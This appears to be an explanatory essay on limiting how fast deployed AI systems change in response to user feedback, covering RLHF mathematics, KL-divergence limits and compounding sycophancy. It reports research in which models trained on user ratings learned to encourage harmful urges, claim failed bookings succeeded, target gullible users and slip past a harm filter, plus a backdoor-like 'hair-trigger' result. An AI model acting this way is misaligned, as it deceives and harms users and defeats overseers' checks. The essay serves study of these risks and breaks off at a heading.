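# Limits on how fast deployed AI systems may change in response to their users

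## How deployed systems learn from their users

Many AI systems keep changing after release, partly in response to how people use them. A music service retrains its recommender, the software that picks the next song, using data on which tracks listeners skip. The company behind a chat assistant trains new versions on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies do this because it usually makes the product better. But the system people use in June may then differ from the one testers examined in January, which raises the question of whether to limit how fast or how far such a system may change.

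In the older picture, an AI system stays fixed once it is deployed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes this picture in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing a model means keeping its weights fixed. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. While the weights stay the same, users have the same model that testers evaluated, so a test result holds until the next release. The essay contrasts this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever programmers accept or reject its suggestions. After six months of these changes, the test report describes a version of CodeBot that is no longer in use.

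Most real systems fall between models that never learn from their users and models that learn from them continuously. A company with a frozen model still collects feedback and trains the next version on it. Users therefore change the model whether the company updates it in a few large releases or many small ones.

### The update loop

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) documents most of the cycle for Meta's chatbot. Users could press on a response and leave a heart, which they did for roughly one message in a thousand. The researchers assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, a response and a label showing whether it got a heart. They oversampled responses with hearts so that these made up a tenth of the set. On this data they trained a small model to predict how likely a response was to get a heart. Then they trained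 the chatbot to write responses that scored well with this predictor and with two others, for helpfulness and safety. Finally, they randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot and counted hearts. Once a company releases the winner of such a test, it can collect reactions to the new version and the cycle starts again.

Training adjusts a model to increase a number called the reward. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of Tab's reward, in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will therefore show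 a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%, even though nobody programmed that threshold. Changing how a reaction is scored changes the model's behaviour. If the score for a rejection were −0.75, the threshold would be 50%.

Most chat responses draw no reaction from users, so developers use a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how people would rate a response. Meta's heart predictor is one example. The standard method for training a language model with a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights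 to make high-scoring responses more likely. The human preferences traditionally came from paid annotators who followed guidelines. Han and colleagues added preferences from ordinary users, who follow no guidelines. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), whether users like an answer is one of several reward signals for ChatGPT, alongside correctness, helpfulness and safety.

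Each pass through training yields a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights that a company can test, release or later restore. A technical requirement pushes some companies to release new checkpoints very frequently. The reinforcement-learning method behind Tab works properly only on data from the version of the model that it is adjusting, known as on-policy data. After one update, the suggestions that users have already accepted or rejected come from an older version, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users to get fresh data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make the same case for Cursor's larger coding model, Composer, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, and add that training on stale data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A rule that slowed releases would therefore delay updates and could also make each one worse.

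The usual last check is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what they do. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but only for the things the company measures and only while the test runs. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender for Yandex Music that receives new weights every ten minutes and was A/B tested for seven days on 15% of users in each group. If the loop ran throughout, that week contained about a thousand sets of weights. A test like this compares two ways of producing models and doesn't include the particular model a listener will use a month later.

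### Measuring how far a model has moved

A limit needs a measure of distance. A language model does not hold one answer to a prompt; it assigns a probability to every possible response and draws from them. Researchers call this rule for choosing a policy. The common way to compare two policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new version P and a reference model Q it is

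D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. Take a user who gets a date wrong, and a model that can do only two things, agree or correct. The reference version agrees 20% of the time and the new one 30%. Then D = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ 0.1216 − 0.0935 ≈ 0.028. If the new version agrees 60% of the time, D rises to about 0.38. Two identical versions score 0. The order matters, too: swapping P and Q in the 60% case gives 0.33, so anyone who writes a limit has to say which version is the yardstick. For a real model nobody can sum over every possible response, and engineers estimate the figure from samples, averaged over many prompts.

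RLHF already uses this quantity. Training usually maximises the reward minus a charge for distance from the starting model,

average reward − (1/β) · D(π ‖ π_base),

where π is the policy in training, π_base the policy it started from, and β the strength of the push, as in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). (Many other papers attach β to the charge itself, which reverses its meaning.) The purpose, according to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), is to stop the model from gaming the reward and to preserve its command of language. Han and colleagues used such a charge to limit drift from their base model. It is worth being clear that this is a price and not a cap. A large enough reward will buy any distance. And if the company takes each new release as the starting point for the next round, the charge begins again from zero every time.

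### Where the change is stored

Where a system stores a change determines who else it affects and how hard it is to undo. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish between changes stored in the current conversation, in an external store and in the model's parameters, which for a language model are mainly its weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) makes the same distinction.

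When someone asks a chatbot to stop using bullet points, the change lasts only for that conversation. Changes stored in external memory last longer. If an assistant saves a note that a user is vegetarian, it can leave the chicken out of a dinner plan a week later. The model's weights stay the same, so deleting the note undoes the change. Training on user feedback does change the weights, which affects everyone who uses the model. When enough programmers reject a certain kind of suggestion, the next Tab checkpoint makes that suggestion less often, even for programmers who liked it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. A company can restore an older checkpoint, but it then loses everything the model has learned since.

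Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count ordinary new releases as continual learning, because a developer decides on each one. This distinction is much harder to apply to Composer than to a model that changes twice a year, because every Composer checkpoint is formally a new release, but to users the sequence looks like one model that never stops learning.

### How fast the loop runs

Recommender systems update fastest, since the tastes they predict can shift within an evening. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Monolith*, a paper on a recommender system built at ByteDance, that updates should come as close to real time as possible. They simulated different schedules on a week of advertising data and measured how often the model ranked an ad that a user clicked above one that the user ignored. The figure was 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates, and 79.80% with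 half-hourly updates, so most of the gain came from moving to hourly updates. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, still think minutes matter, citing industry findings that delays of more than five minutes measurably reduce engagement.

Other systems can be updated less often. The click predictor in *X-split Argus* (2026) lost about 0.05 percentage points of its advantage over the existing production system for each extra day its weights went without training, and its engineers chose daily updates. The video service Tubi also chose daily updates for the ranking model in *TubiFM* (2026). Sometimes the time it takes to retrain limits how often a system can be updated. *When to Retrain* (2026) puts the full run of an industrial retraining pipeline at hours to days.

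| System | What changes | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex Music recommender | Weights | Every 10 minutes; typically 45 minutes from a listening event to a model trained on it | *Sona Technical Report* |
| ByteDance's Monolith (2022) | Entries for single users and items | Every minute or so; the rest of the network daily | Liu and colleagues |
| Tubi video ranking | Weights | Daily | *TubiFM* |
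| Cursor Tab | Weights | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| Cursor Composer | Weights | As often as every 5 hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Weights | Five major updates in about its first year | OpenAI |
| One user's memory | Stored notes | At once: usable from the next turn or session | Pacchiardi and colleagues |

Of the systems in this table, the Yandex music recommender receives new weights roughly ten thousand times as often as GPT-4o did, and Monolith refreshes its entries even more often. A single limit on how fast these systems may change would either severely impair the Yandex recommender or have no effect on GPT-4o.

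### Four things a limit could mean

A cadence limit caps how often a new version may be released, say once a month. Outsiders can easily check compliance, and testers get time to work. But the limit doesn't restrict how much each version may change. GPT-4o was updated infrequently by the standards of recommender systems, yet one update in April 2025 made it so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

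A step limit caps how far one update may move the system from the previous version. Suppose the cap is a KL divergence of 0.03. In the example of the mistaken date, the update that raises agreement from 20% to 30% has a divergence of 0.028, so it passes. The next three updates, to 40%, 50% and 60%, also pass because each is a slightly smaller step than the first. After all four, the model agrees with the user's error three times as often as it did originally, and its divergence from the original version is 0.38, more than twelve times the cap. Composer's schedule allows four updates within a day.

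A cumulative limit caps the total change from a fixed, tested version, however many updates come between. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar limit called drift bounds, with a new evaluation whenever a model changes too much. A cumulative limit doesn't restrict the pace of change, so a company could make all the permitted change in one release. Like step limits, it can also miss a large change on a few prompts if it measures average divergence. If agreement jumps from 20% to 60% on one prompt in a hundred and nothing else changes, the average divergence is only 0.004, even though that prompt may be about medication. And a music recommender has to learn songs released after it was tested, so someone must decide when to update the version used for comparison.

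An exposure limit caps how many people can use a new version of a system before its maker has monitored it for a set time. This limits how many people an unexpected problem can affect, but not how severe the problem is. It also offers little protection against harm that builds slowly or that users enjoy while it happens.

Limits on how often a company releases new versions, or on how many people each version reaches, don't apply to changes in an assistant's memory. A note about one user isn't released as a new version, and it affects only that user. A million assistants can therefore each change in different ways while the model's weights stay the same.

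It is debatable whether any of these limits should exist. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live use is partly self-correcting, because people trying to get work done are hard to fool and each trick the model stumbles on becomes a bug report. That holds where users notice the fault and mind it. Programmers notice broken code, but it is far less certain that people will object to being told they are right. The case for a limit and the choice among the four therefore depend on how much updates change a system, what behavior users' reactions reward, and whether anyone can catch a bad change in time to reverse it.

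## How far one update moves behaviour, and how small updates add up

Whether a cap on each update is enough depends on how far one update moves a model and whether later updates cancel that movement or add to it. For systems trained with RLHF, much of this can be calculated, because the usual training objective, reward minus a penalty for distance from the starting model, has an exact solution. Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia use that solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out how much a single update increases an unwanted behaviour.

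### The effect of one update

The policy that maximises the objective is

π(y) = π_base(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for response y and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In words, training multiplies the probability of every response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The number β, the strength of the push, sets how steeply the factor grows. At β = 0 nothing changes, and as β rises the highest-scoring responses crowd out the rest.

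Now pick a behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. For small β, one update changes how often the model does it by roughly

β × Cov(behaviour, reward).

The covariance measures how closely the behaviour and high reward go together among the responses the model gave before the update. For something a response either does or doesn't do, it equals p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the share of responses that do it and the gap is their average reward minus the average reward of those that don't. If agreeing answers score higher on average, agreement goes up. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees. If a model almost always corrects a certain error, the update will therefore hardly change how often it does so, even if agreeing answers score higher.

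Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 10% of the time, agreeing answers score 1 point higher than corrections, and β is 0.2. The formula gives a rise of 0.2 × 0.09 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points. The exact solution gives 1.95 percentage points, so agreement rises to about 12%.

The approximation uses only average rewards, and when β is large it can get even the direction of change wrong, because exponential weighting magnifies extreme scores. Suppose corrections always score 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which flatter the user especially well, score 5. Agreement averages only 0.25, so a gentle update at β = 0.2 reduces it from 10% of answers to 9%. At β = 2 it rises to 94%, because a score of 5 now carries a weight of e^10, about 22,000. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives the opposite case, in which a few excellent corrections cause strong training to reduce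 sycophancy where weak training would have increased it. A cautious trial run therefore doesn't reliably show whether stronger training will make a model more or less sycophantic.

### How updates compound

In the earlier simple case, agreement starts at 10%, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.2. If the company repeats the update, each time using the version it has just released as the new reference model, each round multiplies the odds of agreement (agreeing answers divided by correcting ones) by e^0.2, or about 1.22.

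| Round | Agreement | KL divergence from the previous version | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 69% | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 86% | 0.003 | 1.58 |

No round moves agreement by as much as 5 percentage points, and all twenty would easily pass a step limit of 0.03. Adding up the steps wouldn't help much either, because the twenty divergences total only about 0.08, a twentieth of the actual divergence from the original. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so splitting a large change into many small ones makes the sum much smaller. Measuring the total change requires comparing the current model directly with the original.

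Adding up the β's also shows the effect of the moving reference. Twenty rounds at 0.2 multiply the odds by e^4, exactly as one round at β = 4 would, so the company has applied twenty times the optimisation pressure written in its training settings. The problem with extreme scores also returns. In the example with the winning flattery, the first two rounds lower agreement to just under 9%, which a team watching those rounds would have reported as an improvement. Agreement then rises back above 10% in the third round and reaches 94% by the tenth.

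If the company instead keeps the original model as the reference, every round solves the same problem and reaches about 12% agreement, however many rounds it runs. A larger β or a larger reward gap would still increase agreement. A cumulative limit holds regardless of β, and a limit of 0.03 would stop the moving-reference process at the fourth round, with agreement at 17%.

Compounding is hardest to notice when the behaviour starts out rare. If the model agrees with a certain dangerous belief 0.1% of the time, the same process raises that rate to 0.7% after ten rounds, 5% after twenty and 75% after forty. At the fastest schedule Cursor describes for Composer, forty rounds would take a little over eight days. Nothing suggests that these growth figures describe Composer's updates, but a company can now run many rounds in the time it might once have spent testing one.

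The example makes three strong assumptions. The first is that training reaches the exact optimum each time, which real training doesn't. The second is that the reward gap stays at 1. In practice a company retrains its reward model on fresh feedback, and the gap might shrink as users tire of flattery, or grow if they come to expect it. The third is that no other reward opposes the shift, whereas a real system has other rewards, some of which penalise false statements. If the gap changes sign from round to round, the shifts in behaviour partly cancel.

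The assumption of an exact optimum matters least of these. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same kind of growth from the individual steps of a training algorithm, for tasks where a program can check the answer. In its equations, the probability of a response changes in proportion to its current probability times its advantage over the alternatives, plus some noise from the choice of examples. Biologists use equations of this form, called replicator dynamics, to describe how a successful variant takes over a population.

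### Whether real reward models favour agreement

Everything so far depends on the sign of the reward gap, which Shapira and colleagues measured using questions from an existing test of sycophancy, mostly trivia and common misconceptions. They added pressure from the user to each question. In one case, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and hesitantly suggests that it can. In others, the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them all with publicly available reward models.

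On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The rate was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so using a larger reward model within that range did not substantially reduce it.

They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation, using best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Raising N strengthens the optimisation without changing the model's weights. As N rose, the share of agreeing answers increased on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

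These results are better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular forecast. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing a model either to back the user or to put accuracy first. The first instruction may also produce warmer or more confident prose, so some of the measured gap could reflect a preference for that style. Deployed reward models are also often much larger than the ones they tested. On most prompts the gap favoured correction, so more optimisation should make the model more truthful there. A company's average sycophancy score could easily improve while the model got steadily worse on a third of the questions.

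The gap comes from the people who compare responses. If they tend to prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. How strongly they prefer agreement matters as well as how often. Raters could favour the agreeing answer in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that scores agreement lower on average, if a few agreeing answers lose very badly. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to mark its confirmation as correct. They did not test this, but a thumbs-up button creates exactly this situation, and experiments that train models on users' own ratings provide relevant evidence.

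### A penalty instead of a speed limit

A company that knows which behaviour it fears could leave the pace of updates alone and change the reward. The proposal in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r(y) − λ · A(y),

where A(y) is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

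λ = max{ 0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀) },

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. In the worked example m₁ is e^0.2 and m₀ is 1, so λ comes to exactly 1 and cancels the advantage of agreement. Agreement then stays at 10% through any number of rounds, with a moving reference or a fixed one. Where the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and training proceeds as before. Of all the policies that keep agreement from rising, this one is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced, so the company gives up as little as possible of whatever else the update taught the model.

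Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It proves these results mathematically but doesn't test them in training, though it cites earlier experiments in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

The weak point is A(y), which requires a detector that can recognise both agreement, often expressed through framing or omission, and that the user's belief is false. The options include asking another language model to judge, training a small classifier and reading the signal from the model's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against such a detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. In the worked example, if the detector misses one agreeing answer in five and the penalty is 1, agreement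 rises from 10% to only 10.4% after one round but reaches 57% after twenty. Nearly all of that agreement is the kind the detector misses, so the detected rate falls from 8% to 4% over the same twenty rounds.

### Traits that nobody is watching for

A penalty also does nothing about behaviour that no one thought to list. Compounding applies to any trait that correlates with reward, and some researchers now want to predict which traits will do so.

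The exact change in a behaviour after one update is its covariance with e^(βr), divided by the average of e^(βr). This is the selection term of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's share changes from one generation to the next, with e^(βr) in place of fitness. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) applies the equation to populations of AI systems that produce successors. It adds a term for transmission, because offspring can differ from their parents for reasons unrelated to selection. Similarly, when a company rebuilds its assistant on a new base model, some of its behaviour will change in ways that no user rewarded.

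Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the cause. *Physics of RL* focuses on reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will score highly and doing that. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

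The earlier numbers suggest why variety would matter. If twenty rounds are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that is rewarded on only one kind is reinforced twice, which multiplies its odds by about 1.5, while a habit that is rewarded on all ten is reinforced twenty times, which multiplies its odds by 55. In the toy model behind *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking eventually dominate, even when it starts out extremely rare.

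Whether this happens in real models is unsettled. Apollo Research and OpenAI took checkpoints from different stages of one training run and taught each of them that its grader and some other authority, such as its users, wanted different things. Later checkpoints were more likely to do what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. For a system trained on its users' reactions, the reaction is a large part of the grade, so the trait that raises the grade in the most situations may be skill at getting good reactions. That is a guess from the theory, and it would be hard to write a detector for this skill.

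### What a KL budget measures

Unlike a penalty, a cumulative limit doesn't require anyone to specify the unwanted behaviour in advance, which is its main advantage. But it needs a measure of distance that grows when behaviour gets worse.

There is some evidence that KL divergence does this. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against imperfect reward models. As the models' divergence from their starting point grew, their quality, as judged by a second model standing in for people, rose at first and then fell. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal reported in *RL's Razor*, first released in 2025, that a model's divergence from its base model on a new task predicts how much it forgets of its old ones. Both findings suggest that a developer can move a model some distance from its starting point, but can also move it too far.

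But KL divergence counts harmless and harmful changes in wording alike. If a model goes from using bullet points in half its answers to using them in 90%, the divergence is at least 0.37, about the same as if it went from agreeing with users' errors 20% of the time to 60%. Harmless formatting changes may make up much of what training does. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features, the patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts or habits, before and after reinforcement learning. The changes were small and gradual, and most of them concerned formatting. Adjusting those features by hand recovered around 80% of the improvement from training. Formatting changes could easily use up a KL budget, and the company would then have to raise the limit or give up harmless improvements.

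The direction of the comparison matters more than it may seem. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study models that reason in writing before they answer and earn a reward only if the final answer is correct. Coding models that earn rewards when their programs pass tests are a close relative. The written reasoning of such models sometimes turns into odd private shorthand, which makes it harder for people to monitor. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, and they prove three theorems about it:

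- Training on the correctness of answers alone puts no upper bound on drift, since the reward never depends on how the reasoning reads.
- Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does bound it, because the examples stay a fixed distance from human language.
- Any cap on drift also caps the reward. For every limit there is a looser one that allows a higher best score.

Within its definitions, the third theorem proves that every drift limit reduces performance. Part of the reason is how the measure treats certainty. The highest-scoring policy puts all its probability on the single most likely answer. With human language in the first position of the formula, the divergence goes to infinity as the model stops giving answers that people might have given. Suppose people split evenly between two answers and the model gives one of them all but one time in a million. The divergence is then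 about 6.2. If the two positions are swapped, as in the RLHF penalty, the divergence in this example can never exceed 0.69. So a model can have a huge language drift without writing anything strange. Sullivan and Koller also leave open how steep the trade-off is, and say that for some combinations of task and model a minimal amount of drift is probably enough for an acceptable score. They measure drift from human language as a whole, whereas a company with a cumulative limit would measure it from its own tested version. The theorems don't establish how that limit would affect performance.

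### When one small step changes a lot

KL divergence compares how models behave. Limiting the training itself is easier, for instance by allowing only a few small adjustments to the weights or only data that someone has checked. But *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a limit does not guarantee anything about how the model will behave.

Part of a neural network can multiply its input by one matrix of weights, W₁, and then by another, W₂. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves the output the same for every input, because A and A⁻¹ cancel. No test based only on outputs can therefore distinguish the new network from the old one. But training adjusts the two matrices separately, so the same training step changes the new network's behaviour differently. Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions,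 someone can choose A so that one step on harmless data makes the network produce a forbidden answer. The more spare parameters a network has, the more forbidden answers someone can hide in it this way.

They then used a different method to build the same weakness into two small open language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained the models to behave well at first but badly after one more training step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. The altered Llama model responded safely to 95% of a set of harmful requests before that step and 9% after it. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6% because it had started giving false answers, and it revealed information that its earlier training had suppressed. It kept most of its general ability.

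The researchers had to work to get this result, and they say they don't know whether anything like it arises in normal training. The unaltered Llama model stayed safe on 97% of the same requests after the same step. A step on maths problems instead of general instructions did almost no harm to the altered model. When the researchers made the step ten times smaller, they couldn't produce a model that passed the tests before it and failed them afterwards. They showed that such models can exist, so passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a model will stay safe after an update, but the result gives little indication of how often a company should expect trouble.

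Even so, the result matters for writing a limit, because neither the size of a weight update nor the harmlessness of the training data is a good measure of how much behaviour changes. Comparing outputs before and after the update would have exposed the altered models immediately, but only if the prompts were harmful requests or trivia questions. A cumulative limit therefore needs test prompts chosen because a change in the responses to them would matter. The company has to run these tests on each new checkpoint, which means every five hours for a model that is updated that often.

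## What models learn when user approval is the reward

To choose good test prompts, a company needs some idea of what users' reactions will teach the model. A thumbs-up from a user looks the same in the data as one from a paid annotator, but users, unlike annotators, are rating answers to their own questions. They usually do so within moments, so the rating can reflect how pleasant the advice was to hear but not how it turned out. The model also has information about the user from the conversation and sometimes from saved notes, while it normally has none about the annotator. Training on users' ratings can therefore teach a model which tricks work on which people, whereas training on annotators' ratings can only teach it tricks that work on annotators in general.

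Users who give ratings are also an unusual group. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share who give explicit feedback at 1–3% and notes that their opinions are often extreme.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) showed that language models tend to confirm what users believe, and gave some evidence that training on human preferences contributes to this. One of its tests compares a model's accuracy on quiz questions asked alone with its accuracy when the user's guess is attached. A wrong quiz answer is a fairly mild harm, so the next question was whether users' own ratings could teach a model something worse.

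### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built a small version of the update loop. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model until ratings stopped rising. They prepared nearly 130,000 opening situations and never used the same one twice in a run, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising replies.

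In the therapy setting, one of four, users describe an urge to drink, gamble or steal, and rate the chatbot higher when it supports the urge. The model learned to encourage these urges. In one conversation it praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from work to pay for gambling.

In the booking setting, the reservation software always returns an error that the user can't see. Users rate the chatbot badly if it admits the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

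In the third setting, users are undecided about doing something risky, such as skipping a dose of medicine. Those who go ahead enjoy it at first and give better ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks. In the fourth setting, users talk about politics, and the model learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme their opinions.

Before training, the model almost always behaved properly, with exceptions in some of its advice to undecided users. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it continued. This surprised Williams and colleagues because their method only reinforces replies that the model already produces. Small differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough to steer the model toward what earned higher ratings. They also trained Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters,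 and concluded that a variety of safety-trained models can learn to exploit users for good ratings.

### When only 2% of users are exploitable

Most people who ask a therapist about their drinking presumably don't want encouragement to drink. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Exploitable users still rewarded any reply that endorsed their plans, while the others rewarded replies that were kind but set boundaries. Each conversation opened with notes about the user, like those an assistant with memory might keep. For exploitable users, the notes mentioned a trait such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot.

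When only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to give them harmful advice while treating the other 98% about as well as before training. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and his wife and wants help. The versions differ only in the character traits listed in the notes. The model suggests that the first Mateo explore the causes of his anger. It tells the second, who believes the chatbot is infallible, that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

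Such notes matter because they can determine whether a harmful reply raises the expected reward. Suppose the reply gains one point with an exploitable user and loses one point with anyone else. It then raises the expected reward only when the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. If 2% of users are exploitable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among exploitable users as among others to favor the harmful reply. A note that the user never questions the chatbot could easily be that informative. If half of all users are exploitable, even a weak cue is enough.

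The cue doesn't have to be related to gullibility, either. In a follow-up with equal numbers of exploitable and other users, the notes differed only in whether the person liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the exploitable group faster than it had with notes about gullibility. In another version, nothing distinguished the users at the start, but the conversations were longer. The model used what people revealed as they talked, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users, against 20% with the others.

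### Why the safeguards failed

To keep teaching the model good behaviour while it learned from users, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data.

Filtering worked better, though not well. The researchers used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify each highly rated conversation, and discarded those it labeled harmful. They tried giving GPT-4o-mini a list of principles, having it score harm on a five-point scale, and using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Harm often fell, but no version solved the problem in every setting.

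In the booking setting, the judge could see the error message, and its instructions explained that hiding an error from the user was deception. The filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When someone asked about tickets for a film festival, it suggested that reading so many subtitles might be tiring and that a shorter film would be a better start. The judge found no lie, even though the user never heard about the error. Carroll, in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, compares this to whack-a-mole, with each detector removing one form of manipulation but leaving the incentive to find a subtler one.

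The failures in the therapy and political settings are more worrying because the judge did catch most of the bad conversations there. The model trained mainly on borderline ones, yet its replies still became plainly harmful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a post about the work, suggests that the model may have extrapolated. If a slightly more indulgent reply always gets a slightly better rating, a model can learn to be more indulgent without ever seeing an extreme example. If that's right, removing every harmful conversation from the data isn't enough. A company would also have to check that users don't consistently prefer the worse of two acceptable replies.

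### What the standard tests missed

In the conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) also tested the trained models on two of Sharma's sycophancy tests and a common test of toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

| Training on user ratings | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in comments on users' work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
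| Therapy, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, safety examples mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better than the original model. The booking model, which had learned to lie about reservations, scored exactly the same as the original. With safety examples mixed in, the therapy model scored better than the original on all three tests, but the examples hardly reduced the harm to therapy users. A company that relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety examples had worked.

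These tests contain quiz questions and unfinished sentences but no conversations with gullible users. Reading real conversations would help, but if the model mistreats 2% of users, an auditor who picks 50 users at random has a 36% chance of picking none of the mistreated ones. A commenter on the post proposed running the tests with exploitable users' notes attached. One of the researchers replied that this would be cheap enough to do regularly and would probably catch some but not all of the harm.

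The model's written reasoning was not much help either to someone checking for signs of bad intent. When Williams and colleagues had the trained model think on a scratchpad before answering, it sometimes described exploiting a weakness, but much more often it gave bad arguments that the harmful advice was good for the user.

The harm took only a few rounds to appear, so limiting releases to one a month would delay it by a few months. The delay helps if someone uses it to run a test that can detect the change. The tests in the table missed it, so a slower company relying on them would have approved the same model later.

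### Whether simulated users are good evidence

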